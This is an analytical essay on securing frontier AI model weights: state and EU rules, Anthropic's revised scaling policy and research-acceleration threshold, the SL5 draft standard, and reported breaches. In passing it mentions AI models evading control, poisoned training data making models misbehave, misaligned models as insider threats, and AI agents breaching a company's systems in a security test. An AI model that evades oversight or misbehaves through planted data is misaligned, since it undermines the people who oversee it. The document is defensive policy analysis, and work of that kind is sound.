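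The AI research threshold also fits SB 53 poorly. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons assistance, serious crimes committed by AI without meaningful human supervision, and models that evade control, but not speeding up AI research. The EU's Code, by contrast, treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk.

### New York drops a stronger duty

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised that version in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) because it required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity protections, and not to release models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The group argued that this would give the public recourse against companies that failed to protect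 them. These requirements were vague, but they didn't depend on what a company had promised.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version she signed on 27 March 2026 closely follows California's law in many respects. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

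The amended text, New York Senate bill *S. 8828*, uses California's computation and revenue thresholds and almost the same provision on unreleased weights. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle security, which is slightly more demanding than California's wording. They have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. As in California, theft counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

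New York also requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate such a model in the state. This duty starts before any test, but developers have to provide only names, addresses, owners and contacts. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the registration system and can write further rules on reporting. The act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, so it probably would not cover a research model kept entirely on servers elsewhere and used only by staff elsewhere.

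| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation line | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Duties in force | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What it requires for weights | "Adequate" security, with no fixed level | A published description that the developer must follow | The same, "in detail" |
| Internal models | Probably covered, with a narrow research exemption | Covered | Covered if they have a link to the state |
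| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General; a state office handles reports and registration |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What computation catches and what it misses

Training computation is a good trigger for starting security work because a developer knows the figure early and an auditor could check it against chip purchases, electricity use or cloud bills. No comparable record shows whether testers tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state law's definitions every year, with the aim of letting developers find out before training whether the law covers them.

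Computation is a much worse guide to danger, because developers keep learning to get the same ability from less of it. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years at the slow end, or in about seven months at the fast end. A fixed threshold would then miss a model as dangerous as those it was meant to cover.

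Counting post-training compute does not close the gap, because some gains take very little compute. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations falls just under the American threshold. Teaching it to use tools would hardly change that total, but if the gain were as large as Davidson and colleagues found on some tasks, it would perform those tasks like a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. Letting a model compute for longer before it answers adds nothing to its training total.

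The threshold also covers many harmless models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter had assumed its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find other ways to limit the rules to the most advanced models.

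Suppose 200 models are over the legal threshold and ten of them are dangerous, so that each has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Under the earlier expected-cost comparison, with its invented figures for theft and harm, early security is worthwhile only if it costs less than about $53 million per model. The $100 million programme in that example would not be worth it, but a register of copies and encrypted storage might be, which is an argument for the Code's staged approach.

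Under EU law, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy or ability to use tools can be decisive. But both procedures depend on evidence that mostly becomes available after the weights exist. California and New York have no such procedure for individual models.

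### Enforcement and the federal gap

The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. New York cannot enforce its amended act until January 2027. Neither the Commission nor California's Attorney General appears to have announced a penalty over weight security by early December 2026. Public penalties are weak evidence about compliance, because both regulators can learn about a company's security only from its own reports or from insiders. The experts behind the Code wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

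Senators introduced the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on the day SB 53 became law. Kwon and Casper found that the bill would give regulators access to code, data and model weights, but that enforcement would begin only at external release. Enforcement would therefore not cover models that developers use only internally. If regulators kept the weights they requested, the government would also hold another copy that someone could steal.

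When New York amended its act in March, Cooley described the two states as leading American regulation without federal legislation in place. There still appears to be no general federal duty to secure model weights. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a federal standard that required only disclosure could prevent the states from requiring more.

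## February 2026 onward: Anthropic withdraws the unconditional promise

Anthropic rewrote the policy containing its strongest promises about weights eight weeks after California began holding large developers to the frameworks they publish. Version 2.2 barred Anthropic from deploying or storing a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards until those safeguards were in place, and required it to stop training comparable models if the security was missing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, drops both rules. It still describes the security a very dangerous model should have, but now mostly as advice to the whole industry.

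### Plans for the company and advice for the industry

Version 3.0 centers on a table that lists, for each dangerous capability, what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it recommends for every leading developer. Under the recommendations, once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to argue strongly that the theft of its weights, even by a thief backed by a top-tier state, would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic thought this would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Its own plans for the same threshold include ambitious security research but don't specify a security level, and it wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

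Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build protections while others carry on without them, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The recommended security is about as demanding as the ASL-4 security that Anthropic used to require of itself at AI R&D-5, its old threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. But SL4 does not protect against the top-priority operations of leading state agencies. A model that doubles the pace of AI research seems likely to be a top priority for them, so SL4 may not be enough to support the argument Anthropic wants developers to make.

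### When Anthropic still promises to wait

An appendix lists the situations in which Anthropic makes promises that depend on its competitors. A "highly capable" model here is one above the automated research threshold.

| Situation | Promise | Does Anthropic have to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
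| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first promise lasts only as long as the developer's lead. In the worked timeline, a developer that had a four-month lead and got its test result at month 6 could resume at month 10, eight months before the security was ready. Theft could also end the delay, because a competitor with a copy of the weights would have caught up.

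The second promise lapses if a single competitor is careless. If there are four competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the chance that all four can is only about 41%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about all of them, but developers publish little about how they guard their weights.

Anthropic has not promised to delay if several companies are close together and at least one is lax. That situation probably describes the industry in 2026 better than either of the first two rows.

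The old promise also had an exception for dangerous competitors, but delay was the default, and Anthropic had to justify departing from it. Since February 2026, Anthropic has been committed to delay only in two fairly unusual situations.

### What remains in force

Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. For models that could help expert teams make new kinds of weapons, it promises protections at least as strong, applied to more uses. The minimum in both cases is therefore ASL-3, which has the gaps against insiders and state attackers described earlier.

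Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for security and other safety work. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic grades itself on them in public and says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it. By April it had launched its planned "moonshot" projects, which look for unconventional ways to protect against the best-resourced attackers, and had replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed another goal on 6 October, almost three months early, by building an automated way of finding jailbreaks and comparing it with the work of outside participants in its reward programme. This is evidence that public goals can produce work on time, but that goal concerned misuse by customers. The launch of the moonshot projects gives little idea of when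 the weights will be safer.

The third instrument is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers all public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks, a category that always includes models doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses such risks. No earlier version of its policy required regular public reporting on unreleased models.

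However, the 30 days start with Anthropic's own decision, and the weights may be months old by then. Version 3.4, the newest, also narrows the group of internal models to those that pose greater risks from automated research or from AI systems pursuing harmful goals. An unreleased model whose main danger was weapons would not have to appear, even though a thief could use it to help make weapons.

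The approval rules became stricter in one respect. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now both approve a Risk Report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. Version 2.0 did not require the Trust's consent. An outside reviewer must also examine any report that covers highly capable models and has significant redactions. Since April, the Trust has been able to request these reviews, and the reviewers have needed its approval.

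Anthropic also remains free to pause. It said so explicitly in April, after readers found version 3.0 unclear, and now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even outside the listed situations. A company can always pause without a policy that allows it, so the clarification is useful mainly as a statement of attitude.

### Why the old research threshold had stopped working

By the release of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic was finding it hard to show that its best model was below AI R&D-4, the old threshold for automating a junior researcher's work. It therefore promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published the first of these, on Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026. The same day, it acknowledged on its policy page how subjective the judgement about the threshold had become.

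AI R&D-4 called for a written case about such risks, so Anthropic was doing the work the threshold required while maintaining that the model had not crossed it. This resembled the precaution it had taken with Opus 4, and it required no additional weight security because ASL-3 was already in place. But if Anthropic had been unable to rule out the next threshold, AI R&D-5, it would have needed ASL-4 security, for which it had published no list of controls. Two weeks after the note on Opus 4.6, it replaced the policy that contained both thresholds.

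The timing supports a suspicion that Anthropic dropped a promise shortly before it had to keep it. Anthropic may also have had an innocent reason, since a threshold that staff can apply only by subjective judgement is a poor basis for a rule that might halt the company.

The replacement started weakly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's first Risk Report on automated research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's own research had also shown how badly calibrated answers to such surveys can be. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before automating all of it.

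### A threshold for the pace of progress

In February Anthropic set the new threshold at a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which was close to the old AI R&D-5 threshold. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) turned it into two tests, and a model that meets either one crosses the threshold.

One is whether Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is whether Anthropic observes, or expects, AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must also plausibly explain much of the doubling. For example, if effective compute normally grows by a factor of 9 each year, the doubled rate is a factor of about 81.

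The second test now applies to a whole company instead of a particular model. It measures the company's speed, and several models, tools and training methods may contribute to it. A security team can't identify a single file that has crossed the threshold, so it has to protect every model that does a significant part of the research.

In July Anthropic made the criteria stricter. Progress must now also be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period it has seen without significant AI help, lasting at least three model generations. Continuing the trend must also seem "likely" to lead to still greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could".

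Suppose, for illustration, that the fastest earlier pace was a factor of 9 a year, but ordinary research has become harder and would now yield only a factor of 6. Doubling a pace squares its yearly factor, so the April threshold would be a factor of 36 and the July threshold a factor of 81. If AI help brings actual progress to a factor of 40, Anthropic has crossed only the April threshold.

Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If AI merely makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, the pace may hold steady. Acceleration is a sensible way to define a runaway process but a poor way to decide how well to guard a model. In the example, a thief would get a model that had turned a sixfold year into a fortyfold one, and it would be just as valuable whether or not Anthropic's overall progress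 was accelerating. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and has said since February that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure, but version 3.4 has none.

### Recognising the threshold before the weights exist

The staff-replacement test requires a model to try out, or at least a confident forecast of one, so the weights will usually exist before anyone knows the result.

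A doubling would be observed even later. With Anthropic's example figures, the normal pace is a factor of 9 a year and the doubled pace is 81, so after six months the two paths are only a factor of 3 apart. If estimates of progress can be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, the ranges stop overlapping only when the paths are a factor of 4 apart, which takes about seven and a half months. In the worked timeline, a model trains in five months, so a developer could start and finish one at the faster pace before it could tell from its measurements whether the pace had changed. The comparison also depends on how fast the company would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe.

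Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Outsiders have a further disadvantage because they mostly see released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. Adding Anthropic's internal models makes the acceleration much clearer.

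Anthropic counts a doubling that it expects, so it can in principle declare the threshold crossed before anyone has trained the model that causes the doubling. A forecast is the only kind of evidence available early enough for a company to start building security, which is why OpenAI's 2023 rule relied on forecasts. But a forecast helps protect weights only if the company has to act on it.

### From the spring to the November filing

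Anthropic's assessments became less reassuring over the year. In April, in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed significant risks with that model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models and that it needed to speed up its work on protections.

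Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August covered models that existed on 15 July, including an internal model that Anthropic called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), this model appeared to be more powerful than the top Mythos model then on offer. Anthropic did not plan to release it and was not slowing development broadly. Axios also reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A rule that applied only at release would never have covered Model 2, but the Risk Report at least disclosed its existence.

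On automated research, Anthropic's leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that compares Anthropic's successive statements. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

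The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty. METR separately estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. With a range that wide, a company could defend saying either that it had crossed the threshold or that it had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the same evidence and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the threshold had already been crossed.

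The rest of the record is easiest to follow by date.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| September | The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| 26 October | Its stock-market prospectus warns that it may recognise a significant acceleration only after the event |
| 2 November | An amended prospectus says that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
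| 9 November | The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 puts the model below the threshold, but calls the assessment uncertain |
| 10 November | A second amendment says that Anthropic has met the threshold |

The judgement of 9 November presumably also applies to Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards on use. The determination a day later does not contradict that judgement, because Anthropic based the determination on its expectations for future models and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on observations of its current models. According to the Mythos 5.2 card, the model also did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff, so the company was relying on the test of pace.

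Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing doesn't name the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects or when. METR could not supply these details, because forecasts for future models were among the material Anthropic had redacted from its assessment. Companies also have legal reasons to err on the side of warning investors in a prospectus. But Anthropic had removed a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold, which suggests more than routine caution.

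Unusually, a developer had declared a threshold crossed before the models it expected to cross it were available. Under Anthropic's policy, that declaration does not trigger a fixed security level. The company still plans its security research, its logs of all critical development work and its reports, and says it is "evaluating the implications". Whether it must delay depends on the appendix. Because Anthropic expects the doubling to come from future models, it arguably "will imminently develop" a highly capable one, which would meet half of the first condition. The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, which Anthropic has not claimed to have.

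### The case for the change and the case against it

That month, Dario Amodei defended the underlying strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argued that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first. He also argued that the industry needs to slow down, and he proposed laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Earlier that autumn, Anthropic had planned a policy framework on the pace of development, due by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

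Keeping a promise to pause alone is expensive and may achieve little if nobody else follows. Anthropic also withdrew its promise openly. It might otherwise have kept the promise on paper while executives quietly reinterpreted it, as seems to have happened with the wording on insiders in 2025.

The collective action argument has the same weakness as the old exit for dangerous competitors: a rival's poor security doesn't make Anthropic's weights less worth stealing unless the rival's model is as good. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is also a reason to protect the weights, since stealing them might be the quickest way for such a state to catch up. The collective action argument is a case against pausing, but a company that builds its security early enough doesn't have to pause, so the argument is no reason to start late or to leave the required level of security unspecified.

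The best evidence for the new policy is what Anthropic has disclosed under it. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports, because the company was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. Anthropic also gave METR unusually deep access. Under the old policy, outsiders could check whether a model had a label such as ASL-3, but could learn less about the reasoning behind it.

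Disclosure is a limited substitute for a rule, though. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain how to put it together. Readers of the public version are in a worse position to judge. If they conclude that the security is inadequate, they also have less basis for objecting than before February, because Anthropic has not promised any particular level of security beyond ASL-3.

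The comparison with the old policy is closest for 10 November. Under version 2.2, a projected doubling of the pace of AI progress would have met the AI R&D-5 threshold. That threshold used the 2018–2024 rate as its baseline and the new one does not, so the two might not have been crossed on the same day. Once AI R&D-5 was met, Anthropic would have needed at least ASL-4 security for the models concerned. Without it, Anthropic would have had to use one of the old fallbacks or invoke the exit for dangerous competitors. Defenders of version 3.0 can fairly say that Anthropic would probably have taken the exit. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation, and Amodei does a good deal of that voluntarily in his essay.

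## Security that must be built years ahead, and how far protection lags in 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, relying on a forecast about future models. SL4 and SL5 security both depend on slow changes to buildings, hardware and staffing, so a developer cannot install either in the weeks after a test result. It has to start before it trains the model that will need that security, and probably before it knows which model that will be.

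RAND (2024) listed eight urgent measures, most of them part of SL3, including moving all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access and running an insider threat programme. It thought a company that prioritised them could finish most of them within about a year. It gave five years as an example of how long defences against the most capable attackers might take, and thought SL5 would probably need help from the national security community.

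SL4 lies between the two and calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers of defence instead of SL3's two, and possibly a different data centre layout. RAND generally advised companies to finish one level before investing in the next, but said that those that must climb several levels within a few years may have to start the slowest work for the higher levels immediately.

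### How much warning a test would have to give

A safety buffer can make up for security that takes a short time to build, but not for security that takes several years. The table assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year, the round figure used earlier for pre-training. It shows how far below the capability level of concern a model would have to be when it set off the alarm if the security is to be ready in time.

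| Time needed to get the security running | Required distance in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 6 months | About 3-fold |
| 1 year | 10-fold |
| 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| 5 years | 100,000-fold |

At this pace, Anthropic's 2023 buffer of six times the effective compute gives about nine months' warning. For three years' warning, testers would have to find signs of danger in a model with a thousandth of the dangerous model's effective compute, and a model that weak would probably fail every relevant capability test. If AI speeds up progress, the same warning time would require an even larger gap in compute. The decision to build SL5 therefore has to rest on a forecast or a general policy of being prepared.

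The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants developers to do the slow work now and leave the most disruptive changes until they are needed. Its participants include security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 of the group's draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They want AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only the measures that companies must plan years in advance.

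Having the option would cut the necessary warning from a thousandfold to about threefold. Anthropic's 2023 tests guaranteed less than that, with a worst-case margin of a factor of 1.5, or about two months. In the worked timeline, a developer that activated SL5 when it got its test result at month 6 would have it running at month 12, seven months after the finished weights first existed. To protect the first checkpoint, the developer would have to activate SL5 six months before training began. The option therefore shortens the exposure a great deal, but a company still needs a forecast to avoid it altogether.

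### Buildings, chips and people

Under the draft standard, every system with a network path to the protected models must sit in a room built like those US intelligence agencies use for secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, shielding keeps stray radio signals in, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Much of this is hard to add to a finished building. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. The rules cover offices as well as data centres, so a company whose researchers work in San Francisco would need such rooms there too.

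A developer has less control over chips, because another company usually makes them. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that keep data encrypted until it is inside the chip, run only approved code, and block access from the host computer even if an attacker controls that computer. Chip designers must include these features before a design goes to the factory, and developing them takes years, so an AI developer has to request them long before the chips go on sale. Current commercial chips offer some of this protection but fall short of SL5. For instance, their makers do not claim to defend against physical attacks.

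Staff vetting is also slow. The draft sorts every job into five sensitivity levels. People at the top level, who act as custodians of the weights, go through interviews and intensive monitoring, accept restrictions that continue after they leave, and undergo a new check every 13 months. A custodian must escort everyone else in the protected rooms. A company that starts vetting only when it activates SL5 will have to keep researchers out until it has checked them, and those may be the people it most needs.

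In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft, task force co-lead Thiergart (2025) explained why AI companies can't simply copy the government's methods. Official clearances take too long, many of the industry's key technical staff are not US citizens, and few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote site.

The costs are very uncertain. Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's report, argued in a 2025 essay for IFP, a US think tank, that full-scale SL5 data centres would need tens of billions of dollars and government ownership. Nevo also proposed starting with small pilot facilities that can run models but not pre-train them. These could serve as emergency storage if a developer discovers only after training that a model needs the highest protection. Copies stored elsewhere before then would already have been exposed, but using an existing facility would end the exposure much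 sooner than building one.

### How the design protects the weights

The SL5 network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Within it, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks that each occupy a single facility. All work that uses the weights directly happens there, including training, running the model and studying its internals. Enclaves run only code that staff have tested and signed, and nobody may write and try out code inside them. Other research takes place in the wider SL5 network, where AI systems can run experiments in confined environments without direct access to the weights.

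Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps how fast data can leave. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on outbound data in 2025, but a physical cap should hold even if an attacker controls the software and nobody notices the theft. The physical cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output researchers need.

In a hypothetical example, a company sets the cap at 1 megabit a second, so a one-terabyte model would take 93 days to leave. If each running copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, the cap allows the full output of about 600 copies. If nine tenths of that text is intermediate reasoning that researchers don't need, deleting it inside the enclave raises the number to about 6,000. Thiergart and colleagues suggest this kind of trimming, and also that the protected model could send out only a plan for an experiment, which a weaker model outside the enclave would carry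 out.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such caps in 2024. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Given the figures above, both sides could be right about different companies, since 6,000 copies might be plenty for one research team but far too few for a company where AI does most of the research.

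Important operations on the weights, or on the keys that encrypt them, require approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian. Thiergart and colleagues consider this rule especially important because private employers can't vet staff as thoroughly as governments can. The draft also covers employees with authorised access, whom Anthropic's 2025 standard left out. A state that had recruited one custodian would still need a second person's approval, although two colluding people could defeat the rule.

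### What a company would give up

The outbound cap makes it difficult to train one model across several sites. In ordinary training, sites regularly exchange updates about as large as the weights. At 1 megabit a second, a site could send about 11 gigabytes a day, or roughly 1% of a one-terabyte update. The draft also forbids direct network links between enclaves at different sites, so staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives.

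Thiergart and colleagues concede that training spread over several sites may become infeasible or need very different methods. In one approach they call speculative, each site does its own reinforcement learning and staff physically deliver the results once a day to be combined. A developer that has already spread its chips over several sites may therefore have to choose between SL5 and its largest training runs. One that is still choosing sites can avoid the problem by putting enough chips in one place, which is another reason to plan security early.

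The design also cannot serve ordinary customers, because they would need a connection from outside. Thiergart and colleagues expect the main user to be a company close to fully automating AI research, whose models would be worth more doing research internally than serving the public. That may be true, but a company that also wants to sell the same model would have to keep a copy on machines that customers can reach. The enclave would then do little to protect the model, since a thief could try to steal that copy instead.

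### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting can be good enough against the most capable states, or whether companies will need access to government clearances and information. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance network link against such states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If it is possible, the rule about carrying drives could be relaxed and training across sites might continue.

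Outsiders could make a model misbehave by planting material in its training data, and the best existing ways of detecting this are not good enough against skilled attackers. The draft requires companies to hold outside data in a separate area until they have screened it, and to pay for research into better screening.

It is also unclear whether suitable chips will arrive in time, how tight the outbound caps should be, and how much employee monitoring the law allows in places such as California. Version 0.1 treats misaligned AI models as a possible insider threat but contains no measures specific to them.

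Who certifies the security may matter most to outsiders. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and the group asks whether this gives real assurance compared with a government check. Experience with Anthropic's ASL-3 standard suggests caution, since Anthropic both had to meet the standard and decided what it meant.

NIST, the US federal standards agency, published an initial draft on AI data centre security in 2026, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The draft analyses threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations. *AI Security Priorities* ranks tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights among the ten most important projects in the field, which suggests an essential part of SL5 still needs to be invented or at least turned into a product.

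### How far developers have got

No leading developer appears to have said publicly which of RAND's security levels it has reached. Their statements are hard to compare because Anthropic and xAI have named attackers they aim to stop, OpenAI has described controls, and Google has assigned levels only to future dangerous models.

Outsiders have given rougher but more direct answers. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (February 2024), Ladish guessed that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3. Ladish had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, when it had two part-time people, and reported that it had since grown to a few dozen. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most companies were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. The table lists these guesses beside RAND's view of how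 long the work takes.

| Level | RAND's view in 2024 | Outside view since |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Most of the urgent measures possible in about a year | Most companies moving into it in May 2025 |
| SL4 | Some measures may take years | A few companies perhaps starting in May 2025 |
| SL5 | Not yet possible; perhaps five years | Option by 2028 or 2029 if the task force succeeds |

If both estimates are right, most companies made modest progress in fifteen months, though RAND had thought a determined company could do most of the urgent work in about twelve. But the estimates are informal, and both come from people who were campaigning for more security. They are also old for this industry, and the 2025 estimate is probably too low for OpenAI given its response to Astra alone.

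The outlook for SL5 is clearer because nobody claims to be close. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at the leading AI companies does not reach SL5, and on the default path it will probably come only after AI can automate AI research. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility or plan could both fully use the most advanced models and defend them against a top state's priority operations.

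The dates now support the task force's worry. If the option is ready in January 2028, the earliest date that fits its target, and a company activates it at once, SL5 will be running by about July 2028, 20 months after Anthropic's declaration. The gap between the need and the protection could be smaller, because the declaration concerned a doubling of the pace of progress, which is less than full automation. It could also be larger, because Thiergart thinks SL5, unlike the lower levels, requires industry and government to work together, and a single company can't make that happen by itself.

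### Breaches that have come to light

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public by early December 2026. AI companies have had several other security problems. In 2025 Thiergart mentioned that a Google engineer had left the company with more than 500 documents about chip design.

In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer. Officials say the engineer secretly installed a recorder to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI found the device around 30 September (TechSpot, *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room*, 2026). The company said it saw no sign that anyone had accessed model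 weights.

Even a perfect enclave would not stop spies from stealing the methods that make AI systems better. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), these methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some can leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. A thief with the methods still needs the computing power to train a model, but that is not a major obstacle for a large state or a rival company.

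The same month, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under twelve hours through another company's software. They reported reaching salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

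The Cathedral case is some evidence that Anthropic keeps its weights well apart from its ordinary office systems. It is weaker evidence that the weights are safe, because the intruders were researchers who announced what they had done. A spy agency would have had more time and a strong reason to keep the break-in secret.

### What the lack of a confirmed theft is worth

One explanation for the clean record is that security has been good enough. Weights are large, companies have added controls around them since 2023, and the intrusions that became public did not reach them. This explanation is most convincing for thieves who would publish the weights or demand money for them, since the victims and the public would probably find out. The leaks of 2023 and 2024 that RAND counted became known because copies circulated online.

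The other explanation is that somebody has stolen weights without the public knowing. RAND noted that most intrusions by the most advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Ladish argued that most state attacks are never detected, because most targets on leaked US National Security Agency lists had never appeared in public reports of attacks. A company that discovered a theft might also keep it secret, which California's narrow reporting rule would usually allow.

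The larger the share of thefts that would stay hidden, the less reassuring it is that none has come to light. The table starts from an assumed 20% chance of at least one theft and shows the chance that remains after accounting for the lack of known thefts.

| Chance that a theft would stay hidden | Remaining chance that a theft has happened |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 5% |
| 50% | About 11% |
| 90% | About 18% |

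The 20% is an invented starting point, but the pattern holds for others. The top row seems roughly right for criminals who want publicity or a ransom, so the lack of reported thefts is good news. For state spies, the bottom row is more realistic, and the lack of reports hardly changes the estimate. The clean record therefore supports the view that companies have coped with the attackers SL3 is meant to stop, but it provides very little evidence about those SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

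It is also possible that the most capable attackers have not tried very hard. Ladish pointed out that advanced states can compromise almost any target but must choose carefully, because their best tools are expensive and lose their value once discovered. Until recently, a state might reasonably have preferred other targets to a chatbot that a newer model would overtake within months. A model that speeds up AI research is a much more valuable target, so past restraint would be a poor guide to the next few years.

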